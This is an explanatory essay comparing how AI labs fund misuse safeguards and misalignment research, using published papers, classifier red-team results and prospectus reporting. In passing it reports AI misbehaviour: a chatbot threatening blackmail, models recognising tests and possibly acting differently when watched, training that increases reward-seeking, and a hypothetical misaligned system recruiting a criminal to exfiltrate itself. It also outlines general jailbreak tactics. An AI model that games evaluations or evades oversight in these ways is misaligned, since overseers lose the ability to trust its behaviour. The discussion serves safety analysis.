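# Why AI Labs Find Misuse Safeguards Easier to Fund

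## What are misuse safeguards, and why would a company pay for them?

A misuse safeguard is a measure that makes it harder for people to do harm with an AI system, or easier to catch them when they try. The companies that build the most capable AI models ("labs" such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) train their models to refuse dangerous requests, run software that blocks dangerous answers, watch for patterns of abuse and close offenders' accounts. All of this costs money, and some of it annoys paying customers. The usual explanation is that labs pay anyway because the work has measurable results, protects the brand, helps sales to businesses, gives regulators something to check and fits the labs' own safety policies. Critics suspect that it also lets a lab look careful while harder problems are underfunded. Both claims involve a comparison between misuse and another kind of danger,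 misalignment.

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately does with the help of an AI system. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts linked to romance scammers, and that several account holders had used its chatbot, ChatGPT, in crimes where they posed as a dating agency or a law firm. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, nothing has to go wrong between the user's intention and the system's behaviour, so making a model follow instructions perfectly does not prevent misuse. The important factor is uplift, which is how much more the person can do with the model than with other available tools.

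Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developer does not want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an early version of a leading chatbot, which occasionally threatened people even though nobody had intended it to. One user reported the message "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you".

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes misuse from misalignment by whether the user or the AI has the bad intent. It counts harm as misalignment only if the system causes it "knowingly", in a loose sense of the word. If an AI agent running a power grid burns out a line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance, the paper classifies that as a mistake. Misuse and misalignment can also occur together. For example, a misaligned system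 might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of itself.

### One harmful request, layer by layer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a program that breaks into a hospital's network and locks the files until the hospital pays. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published descriptions of their safeguards against such requests. The details differ, but both companies apply the safeguards in roughly the same order.

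The first obstacle to misuse is the model. After a model has learned language from a large body of text, its developers train it further, partly to decline harmful requests. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists recognising attempts to produce malicious code among the skills its model Claude learns this way. A blunt request will therefore usually fail, so the attacker rewords it, perhaps claiming to be a security tester or saying that the target hospital is fictional. Tricks that get a model to give answers its safeguards should block are called jailbreaks, and refusal training does not stop them all. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the preparations for its model GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyberattack jailbreaks, up from 59% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves about one in twelve for other safeguards to catch.

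The next layer of safeguards is classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and flag or block the harmful ones. Anthropic runs several at once during a conversation, each looking for one type of harm. If a classifier flags a likely attempt to get malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer elsewhere, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the answer altogether. Anthropic's classifiers are expensive to run because they process trillions of tokens (word fragments), which takes computing power. They also occasionally block a harmless request, which is called a false positive.

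A patient attacker who wants help with ransomware might never mention it. Instead, he might ask twenty small questions about encryption, network scanning and remote access, from three accounts over two weeks, each of which could plausibly come from a system administrator. To catch him, the company has to connect the questions. Anthropic does this by summarizing individual interactions and looking for suspicious patterns across the summaries. This requires keeping the data for a while, which is why Anthropic began holding data for 30 days with the model Claude Fable 5, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Many business customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. They wanted zero data retention, a contract term under which the AI company keeps no copy of requests and answers. To address this, Anthropic plans to store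 the data in the customer's own cloud account and send any warnings to the customer's staff.

When an automated system flags an account, a person may review it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this process, mainly for cases involving violence. A trained reviewer reads the conversation in context. If the user has committed an offence that merits a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to prevent new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI notifies law enforcement when conversations show an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

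Limits on access are set before a request arrives. Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher-risk. OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at first, with a programme for defenders to follow. Anthropic lets some users work with models whose output certain classifiers do not restrict, after manually checking their organisation's legitimacy, their compliance with Anthropic's policies and their information security. Giving vetted customers a model with fewer restrictions is called trusted access, and the man who wants to attack the hospital would have to pass as a defender to get such a model.

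He might still succeed. In October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned in it that attackers may get around its classifiers and monitoring, that these can become outdated, and that someone may disable them by accident. How well Anthropic can verify a customer also depends on the channel the customer comes through.

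Some of these safeguards also work against misalignment. With Astra, OpenAI deployed classifiers that check the model's own reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can halt a task. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) that this monitoring comes at a "significant compute cost". So at least one lab pays for work on misalignment as well as misuse, and the claim here is only that misuse work is easier to fund.

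### Three incentives

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) list reputation, regulation and usefulness as three incentives for companies to do safety research. They made the list to supplement a count of published papers, since labs don't publish all their research. The list covers safety research in general, and the three incentives don't apply equally to misuse safeguards.

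Reputation is one reason for a company to pay for misuse safeguards. A lab known for safety should find it easier to attract staff and customers, and safeguards make its model less likely to be involved in a scandal. Safety work does more for a lab's reputation when outsiders can see it. Delaney and colleagues list content filtering among the more visible safety measures and contrast it with research in which scientists deliberately build small misaligned models to study them. Customers and journalists seldom ask for that research, and news of it could alarm them.

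Regulation also mostly favors misuse safeguards. Labs do safety work to comply with rules, and a model that won't explain how to commit a crime is less likely to break them. Misalignment research, by contrast, can weaken a company's legal position. Delaney and colleagues note that if a lab has shown in its own experiments that its models can deceive people, a court may be more likely to find it negligent when something goes wrong.

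The best-known case of safety work making models more useful comes from alignment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's ratings of answers to train a model. Researchers developed it as a safety technique, and it also made chatbots much more helpful. Before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that developers overwhelmingly preferred models trained to follow users' intentions, although the company had not originally developed them for commercial reasons. Blocking a request doesn't make a model more helpful to the person who made the request. Misuse safeguards bring in revenue indirectly, by letting a company sell a model that it would otherwise hold back. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model, and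 delaying a model also delays the revenue from it.

Anthropic's prospectus mentions two of these incentives. The company wrote that if its models develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, the result could be more "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", as quoted in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The filing's risks include weapons and cyberattacks by bad actors as well as "misaligned behavior" by the models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. This is some evidence that the company sees both misuse and misalignment as threats to its business, but weak evidence about spending, because companies about to sell shares routinely list every risk they can identify.

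People at these companies may also fund safety work because they care about it, but Delaney and colleagues left this motive off their list of incentives. They grant that reducing large-scale risks was an important motive in the founding of all three labs they studied, and that the values of staff or leaders may produce more safety research than the incentives would. But they argue that it is unclear how such values would affect the choice between kinds of safety research, and that companies may become more profit-driven as the stakes grow. This is a sensible reason to keep values out of a comparison between categories, but it does not show that values make no difference there. Their own findings suggest that values sometimes do, since Anthropic researchers pioneered the study of deliberately misaligned models, which is about the least attractive work a company could choose based on the three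 incentives.

### A budget rule, with invented numbers

The incentives can be put into one rule. A company should fund a safeguard if the expected loss it avoids, plus the revenue it makes possible, exceeds its cost:

(p₀ − p₁) × L + R > C

Here p₀ is the chance of a failure in a given year without the project, p₁ is the chance with it, L is what the failure would cost the company, R is the added revenue and C is the project's cost. Reputation and regulation mainly affect L, through lost customers, fines and lawsuits, while usefulness affects R.

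Take two projects that cost $10M each. Every figure here is invented.

The classifier project cuts the yearly chance of a $300M failure from 10% to 4%. Six per cent of $300M is $18M. The classifiers also satisfy some cautious customers, which makes $20M of sales possible. The total is $38M against a cost of $10M. (Strictly, only the profit on those sales should count. It makes no difference to the decision, since the $18M would cover the cost if there were no sales at all.)

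The misalignment project lowers the chance of a failure that would end the $100 billion company running it. The reduction is somewhere between 0 and 0.1 percentage points, and no test narrows that range, so the project is worth between nothing and $100 million. It breaks even at a reduction of 0.01 percentage points, which is within the range.

Someone who treats every value in that range as equally likely will estimate the project's worth at $50M, more than the classifiers. A colleague who thinks the research has a four-in-five chance of achieving nothing, but otherwise agrees, will estimate $10M, which only just covers the cost. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, and no available experiment can settle their disagreement. A larger company has the same problem. CBS News reported that Anthropic's value could top $1 trillion, and at that size the break-even point falls to one chance in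 a hundred thousand, which is no easier to check.

The width of the range matters because budgets pass through many hands. Whoever proposes the classifiers can bring figures that a finance department knows how to question, while the case for the misalignment project rests on somebody's judgement about a tiny probability. The classifier project is therefore easier to defend, even if the misalignment project is worth more. For a single decision-maker who wants to maximise expected value, it seems right to ignore the width of the range and compare the best estimate for each project, which favours the misalignment project if that estimate is $50M.

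The example's most important assumption is that the company knows the 10% and 4% figures. Real estimates of misuse risk may be much less certain. If so, the classifier project has less of an advantage, though the company would still get the sales.

L is the company's loss, so harm to outsiders appears in neither sum. When a scammer empties someone's savings account, the victim's loss counts only to the extent that it harms the company through a court, a regulator or the press. Economists call a cost that falls on third parties an externality, and OpenAI conceded in its 2022 post that externalities can make something useful to a customer bad for society. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic wrote little in the filing about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus exists to inform investors, so the omission is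 unsurprising, but the budget rule leaves out the same risks.

A failure can cost the company more than it costs outsiders, or less. Anthropic told investors, according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*, that behaviour resembling blackmail by a model could damage its reputation whether or not anyone came to harm. Now suppose that a failure would cost outsiders $3bn and the company only $50M, and that a $10M safeguard with no effect on sales would cut its yearly chance by the same six percentage points. The safeguard would spare outsiders $180M a year in expected harm, but it would be worth only $3M to the company, so under the rule the company turns it down. With misalignment the gap could be far larger, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. In the invented example, a failure that ends the company counts as a $100bn loss, however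 much damage it does to anyone else.

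## Do labs spend more on misuse than on other safety work?

The available evidence does not show that labs spend more on misuse than on other safety work. The safety papers they publish focus more on other kinds of work, and the headline figures on one lab's staff and spending do not separate misuse from other work. Labs also have good reason to keep their defences against misuse secret, so their papers probably understate how much of this work they do.

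Misuse work could be easier to fund and still get less money. For example, a lab might approve a $10M classifier project in one meeting and $50M of misalignment research only after a year of argument. Total spending is therefore an imperfect test of which work is easier to fund, but it is still worth checking because a strong and lasting preference for misuse work should have some visible effect on what labs do.

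### What three labs published

Delaney and colleagues counted the papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 by searching the companies' websites by hand and a large archive of research papers by keyword, counting only papers whose first author worked at one of the three. They put each paper in the category that fitted it best, and added two categories that researchers elsewhere had explored but for which they found no company papers.

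| Kind of research | Papers | Share | Possible use against misuse | Possible use against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Trains models not to advise on crimes | Trains models to act as people would approve |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | Could reveal dangerous abilities | Could reveal deception or unwanted goals |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Resists jailbreaks | Prevents unintended behaviour in new situations |
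| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Test whether a model can help design weapons | Test whether a model could evade oversight |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% | – | Measures and reduces attempts to gain power |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | – | Detects or discourages lying by a model |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | – | Seeks kinds of AI that are easier to prove safe |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% | Removes knowledge useful for bioweapons | Could remove a model's knowledge of how people oversee it |
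| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | – | Tests remedies on small models that researchers train to misbehave |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | – | Prevents harmful interactions between AI systems |
| Control | 0 | 0% | – | Limits the harm a misaligned model can do |

Every category that helps against misuse can also help against misalignment, so the counts don't give a separate total for each problem. Misuse work makes up 52 of the 80 papers (65%) if it includes all those on human feedback, robustness, evaluations and unlearning, but only two papers if it includes just those on unlearning.

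The human feedback papers cause most of this uncertainty. Without them, robustness, evaluations and unlearning have 21 papers, while interpretability, power-seeking, honesty and model organisms have 26. Not all of the 21 are about misuse, but even if they were, misuse would still have fewer papers.

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to work out how it reasons. Incentives alone don't easily explain the field's large share. Delaney and colleagues expected that customers would take little notice of interpretability and that its economic benefits would be indirect. It might help a lab recruit technical staff or comply with rules requiring AI decisions to be explainable, but a lab might also worry that progress would bring such rules sooner. Anthropic produced most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history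 may explain why.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, the company is a public benefit corporation. It has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and against its stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI. This legal form allows Anthropic to fund research that the budget rule would reject, but it doesn't show whether the company did so with interpretability.

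The 80 papers are also a biased sample of the labs' work. A lab that finds a way to stop a jailbreak has a reason not to publish it, since attackers would read the paper. Delaney and colleagues think robustness research may be especially likely to stay unpublished, whereas interpretability research is relatively unproblematic to publish. Robustness's 13% share is therefore probably too low relative to interpretability's 24%, but nobody outside the labs can say by how much. Labs may also withhold research that makes their models more useful, because competitors could copy it, and this could affect the counts for human feedback and honesty.

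A lab with a zero in the table may still have done relevant work. For example, Google DeepMind had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for how AI agents cooperate, but the keyword search missed it because its title contained none of the keywords.

### Few papers on AI in everyday use

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a much larger sample of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at six American universities or at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). They used keywords and then a language model to identify 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half the paper.

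By this count, the companies produced 1,527 papers. Only 67 of them, or 4%, dealt with a set of high-stakes risks in deployed systems, including medical and financial uses, misinformation, persuasion, false statements by models and copyright. The universities' share was 6%.

The 4% is a share of all 1,527 of the companies' papers on generative AI, and only about one in six of those was about safety or reliability. The figure also depends on a list of search terms. The list includes "phishing" and "disinformation", which are forms of misuse, and "hospital", "advertisements" and "copyright law", which mostly are not. It doesn't include jailbreaks, malware or weapons. The low figure therefore shows that labs published little about certain everyday risks, but it is weaker evidence about misuse.

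Only four papers in the study's entire database, including those from universities, addressed moderation and filtering. That category includes classifiers, a misuse safeguard that labs run on a very large scale. If labs were putting most of their publishable research effort into misuse safeguards, there should be more than four such papers.

The study also casts doubt on the idea that legal and reputational incentives explain the preference for misuse work. By early 2025, according to Strauss and colleagues, AI developers faced nearly 30 copyright lawsuits, and false legal citations from chatbots had created serious liability risks. Yet, adjusted for authorship, the companies' output was two papers on copyright and six on persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour.

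Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap partly to legal risk, since a company's records may contain evidence of bias or manipulation that it would rather not publicize. If they are right, fear of a lawsuit can discourage a company from publishing research on a harm, and perhaps from doing the research. Concern about liability, which makes companies reluctant to study deliberately misaligned models, could then also make them reluctant to study harms from ordinary use.

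They also give an explanation unrelated to profit. They think research on alignment and evaluations grew out of a philosophy concerned with unlikely but catastrophic events, and that this philosophy shaped what the labs chose to study. They do not test this explanation against the commercial one, and they could both be true. But if researchers' beliefs affect what labs publish, commercial incentives are only part of the explanation.

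Labs' announcements give a different impression from their published research. Strauss and colleagues complain that companies' occasional disclosures about risk focus almost exclusively on malicious use. In one, Anthropic described people using Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of fake political accounts. Strauss and colleagues argue that such findings have not led to proportionate investment in research on safeguards for deployed systems. They may be right, but they infer investment mainly from papers. Anthropic could have spent heavily on catching fraudsters without publishing its methods, since publishing them could help fraudsters avoid detection.

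### Predictions and later trends

In September 2024, Delaney and colleagues used their analysis of incentives to predict little growth in labs' research on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, and somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. These predictions make their explanation easier to test, because if labs took up research they had no incentive to do, incentives alone would not explain what labs fund.

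The prediction about control looks right so far, although the evidence is examples rather than a count. In 2025, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed monitoring and access controls to limit harm even from a misaligned model. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra for unauthorised behaviour is similar work. Delaney and colleagues had seen only a modest incentive for such work. They knew of no regulation on it and speculated that companies might dislike the publicity from a technique that assumes their models have bad intentions. The main benefit they saw was that a company might be able to release a model it could not otherwise trust. OpenAI's delay to Astra, partly for such protections, fits this.

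The prediction about multi-agent safety also has some support. Strauss and colleagues found that research on the safety of AI agents was absent from the companies' work, despite a boom in products that use agents. However, their data end in March 2025, only eight months after the last of the 80 papers.

Research on model organisms would be the most informative test, because none of the three incentives favours it. Delaney and colleagues acknowledged that Anthropic might continue this research anyway, so regular papers from Anthropic would not disprove the prediction, though they would be an example of a lab acting against its incentives. Regular papers from OpenAI or Google DeepMind would be stronger evidence against the prediction. The counts by Strauss and colleagues cannot settle this, because they group deception and power-seeking with work on making models helpful in a broad alignment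 category.

If a prediction turns out wrong, the reason may be that incentives changed. Delaney and colleagues expected more research on power-seeking once models became capable of it, since companies would then have an immediate reason to act. Research on model organisms could grow in a similar way, because a lab whose models misbehave in public has a commercial reason to study misbehaviour that it may not have had in 2024. Defenders of an incentive account could explain almost any result by saying afterwards that the incentives changed, so it matters that Delaney and colleagues wrote down in advance which changes they expected.

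Safety research across the field has moved towards subjects closer to misuse. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling grew from 18% of safety papers to 60%, while interpretability fell from 56% to 33%.

Interpretability's share of safety papers fell because other safety subjects grew faster. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of all papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 while the conferences almost tripled in size, which took the total from roughly 35 safety papers a year to about 1,300. Interpretability papers therefore increased from about 20 to more than 400, despite their smaller share.

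Silva's count is weak evidence about labs because it covers both universities and companies. But it raises the possibility that corporate incentives are not the main cause of the shift, since university departments have no business customers and no chatbot's reputation to protect. Testing this would require a breakdown by employer. If academics moved towards robustness and defence as quickly as companies did, the cause is probably something they share, such as the convenience of the experiments. If companies moved faster, that would support the commercial explanation.

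Silva is concerned about harm from ordinary use, where neither the user nor the model need intend anything bad. Comparing misuse with misalignment leaves this harm out. Of 2,182 safety papers, only eight mentioned race, and none made it a central subject. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of AI ethics papers. Strauss and colleagues likewise found that research on bias, which also concerns harm from ordinary use, was far more prominent at universities than at companies. A lab could favour work on misuse over work on these harms and still publish more on misalignment than on misuse.

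### Staff, money and computing power

Paper counts leave out much of the cost of misuse safeguards, because running classifiers and reviewing accounts produce no papers. A lab with ten misuse researchers and fifty misalignment researchers might still spend more on misuse when the cost of running its safeguards is included.

According to The Indian Express' report on Anthropic's prospectus, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, equal to 55% of its revenue. If misuse classifiers accounted for 1% of that spending, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would have cost about $90 million in six months. A safeguard could therefore cost more than a sizeable research team while taking up a tiny part of the computing budget.

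The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives the company's headcount as about 5,300. Neither the headcount nor the computing bill shows how much Anthropic spends on safety or how it divides that money between misuse and misalignment. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed $200M to work with governments on studying AI's effects on economies and society, which is neither misuse nor misalignment work.

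Counts of safety staff or job advertisements would be better evidence about research than papers are, because they would include people whose work stays secret, but they would still leave out computing costs. The number of pages on each risk in a lab's system cards, the reports that accompany new models, would be a poor substitute for either count, because a lab can write forty pages about a test that took two people a week.

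Even with a complete set of accounts, some spending would be hard to classify. Suppose a monitoring system stops an AI agent from breaking into a company's network. The agent may have been following a criminal's instructions, or it may have decided to break in by itself while doing a harmless task. The same software stops it either way, so an accountant could reasonably charge its cost to misuse, to misalignment or to both. A lab could therefore choose the split that made its spending look balanced.

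Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the first of the prospectus's 88 risk factors is about models behaving in misaligned or autonomous ways, rather than about misuse. The order is weak evidence about budgets, because lawyers have their own reasons for putting one risk before another. thezvi thinks that Anthropic, which wants to look like a normal company to investors, is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" in the filing. If so, even a careful reader would underestimate what the company will give up for safety.

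A lab's spending on misuse safeguards does not include the revenue it gives up. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, which also delays any revenue from it. Banning customers costs revenue too. According to Mint, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. On revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, which Anthropic would lose if it caught and banned all of these customers. Much of it may have come from other AI companies that were training their models on Claude's answers, which is more a commercial problem than a danger to the public.

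## Why is misuse easier to measure than misalignment?

The budget rule requires an estimate of how much a safeguard lowers the chance of a failure. Nobody can observe that chance directly, but with misuse safeguards a lab can measure several things that plausibly bear on it, then measure them again next quarter to see if they have improved. Misalignment researchers can produce measurements too, but these are much harder to interpret, partly because a model may detect that it is being tested.

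### What a safeguards team can report

A team that runs classifiers can start with the attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that get a harmful answer. It collects a few thousand attacks, runs them against the guarded model and counts how many work.

That figure is meaningful only alongside the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests blocked, because a classifier can stop every attack by blocking everything or avoid false positives by blocking nothing.

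A fixed collection of attacks becomes outdated because real attackers change their methods when the old ones fail. Labs therefore also use red teaming, in which they invite people to attack the system however they like, and record how many hours pass before someone finds a universal jailbreak. This gives a rough idea of how much effort a criminal would need.

Finally, classifiers add to computing costs. If a lab spent $1 billion a year on answering requests (an invented figure), classifiers that added 24% to that bill would cost it $240 million a year, and classifiers that added 1% would cost $10 million.

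### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published all four figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how they work. The team wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, the "constitution", and had a language model turn it into many example requests and answers. They then trained two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the model's answer as it appears and can stop it before it is complete.

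The paper's best-known results come from two different versions of the system. About 183 human red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions for rewards of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 attacks they submitted got all ten answers. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site, which would have made it very hard to sell.

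The improved version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted topics, and the team tested it automatically on questions about chemical weapons. The attack success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and compute use rose by 23.7%. The rise in refusals amounts to about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post with the same title as the paper, notes that it was not statistically significant. The 3,000 hours of testing were done on the earlier version, so they should not be cited alongside the 0.38-point increase as if both described the same system.

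Anthropic then opened the system to the public in February 2025, and 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days. On the last two days, four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged to be universal.

A year later, the follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reported that attackers had got past the older design by splitting up harmful requests or by having the model disguise its answers. A single classifier that reads the request and the answer together is harder to fool this way, but it cost 50% more to run than the older pair. To reduce the cost, the team put a much cheaper check in front of it, a "probe" that does a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces as it writes. The probe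 sends about 5.5% of traffic on to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block. Since the probe doesn't refuse anything by itself, it can be oversensitive without annoying users.

| System | Result under attack | Refusals on ordinary traffic | Added computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype (2025) | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours | About 44% | High, no figure given |
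| Improved version (2025) | 4.4% of automated attacks succeed, against 86% without classifiers | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 23.7% |
| Public demo (February 2025) | One universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours | – | – |
| Successor (2026) | No universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours | 0.05% | About 1% |

The fall in cost is the most convincing improvement, while the fall in refusals is smaller than it looks. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues also ran their own build of the older design, which refused only 0.073% of traffic. Compared with that build, the new design cuts refusals by about a third.

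The evidence that the successor is harder to break is even weaker. Red-teamers found one serious hole, an attack that gets substantial answers to more than five of the eight target questions, in about 198,000 attempts. They found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. If the two systems were equally easy to break, we would expect between three and four holes in 198,000 attempts, and there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation treats every attempt as independent, but attempts by the same person are not, which weakens the evidence further. The successor is probably more robust, but one more serious hole would have changed the reported conclusion.

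The number of hours also depends on who attacks the system. For an intermediate version, the paid red-teamers found no jailbreak that made the system answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with a lot of effort and some automated tools.

When Anthropic announced the 2025 results, the software developer Simon Willison objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks because he thought an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still show worrying gaps. Nine of the submitted reports got substantive answers to more than six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues defend the stricter standard by arguing that a person without training has to get through many steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so he needs a method that works nearly every time. If he gets full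 answers to 60% of his questions, he gets all the answers he needs for a ten-step process about 0.6% of the time. The argument seems right for that person but weaker for someone with a chemistry degree who is stuck on only two of the ten steps, because a partial jailbreak may be enough for him.

These faults in the figures are real but ordinary, and a lab can reduce most of them by paying for more testing. Testing is also useful because a classifier should give a red-teamer and a terrorist the same result if they type the same words.

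### When almost every request is harmless

A false-positive rate of 0.1% sounds negligible. Whether it is depends on how rare the attackers are.

Suppose a lab receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 10,000 requests. Only 95 of the 10,095 daily flags are correct, or 0.94%. If a person spent five minutes on each flag, the lab would need about 105 reviewers working eight-hour days.

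If the team halves the false-positive rate to 0.05%, the classifier still catches 95 attackers but raises only about 5,000 false alarms. The share of flags that are real attackers nearly doubles, to 1.9%, and 53 reviewers are enough. If the team instead keeps the original false-positive rate and improves detection until the classifier catches all 100 attackers, that share rises only from 0.94% to 0.99%. This barely changes the reviewers' workload, but it stops five more attackers a day. If one of them was making a weapon, stopping that attacker is worth far more than the salaries of 50 reviewers.

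A second check on the flagged requests helps much more. If it keeps 95% of the harmful requests and only 1% of the harmless ones, about 90 harmful and 100 harmless requests remain, so nearly half of the remaining flags are correct. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If both wrongly flag the same chemistry homework, the second check doesn't remove the error. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their probe and full classifier overlapped less than those of two full classifiers, which is part of why the combination worked well.

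Because attackers are rare, a lab also knows its false-positive rate better than its detection rate. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so the share that the classifier blocks is a good estimate of how often it blocks harmless requests. Anthropic got its 0.05% this way, from a month of real traffic. Nobody can count the attacks that went unnoticed in the same month. The 95 out of 100 in the example would have to come from attacks that the lab or its red-teamers made up, and real attackers may be better or worse at evading the classifier.

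An average refusal rate also doesn't show who gets blocked. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. A rate of 0.05% could mean that every user has one request in two thousand refused, or that most users never see a refusal while a toxicologist sees one every day.

### Testing a model that may recognise the test

A misalignment test usually puts a model in a situation where it could do something its developer doesn't want, such as deceiving a user or sabotaging work, and records what it does. This shows how the model behaves in the test, but the lab wants to know the model's goals, because they determine what it will do in situations nobody tested.

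Two models could both complete a hundred safety tasks honestly, even if one would do so anywhere and the other did so because each task looked like a test, and would cut corners if it thought nobody was checking. Their transcripts could be identical, and running another hundred tasks of the same kind would not separate them. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this argument formally. It adds that a model may behave differently in tests innocently, because it learned habits that happen to fit test-like inputs, or strategically, because it is serving different objectives in different settings, and the tests can't be used to tell which.

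This is a practical worry because models can often recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models transcripts of tests and of real use, and asked them questions designed to reveal which ones they thought were tests. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

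Models also say, without being asked, that they suspect they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% later on. These figures are only a lower limit on how often it recognised a test, since a model can do so without saying so. Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden pursuit of misaligned goals, reports in its summary *Scheming research* that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of test awareness it had seen by May 2026.

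Models' awareness of being tested also makes it harder to judge whether a remedy works. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI reported that a training method greatly reduced covert misbehaviour in their stress tests, but warned that models' growing ability to recognise the tests complicated the result. The training may have made the models more honest, or it may have made them better at noticing when their honesty was being tested. Either would lower the measured rate of misbehaviour. Anyone applying the budget rule to this method therefore has a good figure for misbehaviour in tests but none for p₁, the chance of a failure with the project in place. Apollo also reported in July 2026 that the reinforcement learning that labs use on their commercial models increases the models' tendency to do whatever they believe their grader rewards.

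A model may recognise a test without gaming it. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can tell tests from real use when asked, not how often they think about the difference unprompted or act on it. There is some evidence that this awareness affects behaviour, since several teams have changed models' safety-related behaviour by turning the internal signs of awareness up or down. Awareness is also hard to measure. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, about 11% of the variation in scores came from which model had written the real-use transcripts.

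Misalignment researchers also have few confirmed cases to learn from, whereas a classifier team can collect thousands of successful jailbreaks and check its graders against them. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested four models for sabotage of safety research, the researchers used an AI grader to look for sabotage in the transcripts. A person checked a sample of the grader's flags, and every one was a false alarm. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the grader was hard to tune without any confirmed cases, so the researchers relied on people reading transcripts. The base-rate problem applies here too, and the number of real cases might be zero.

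### Better tests for misalignment

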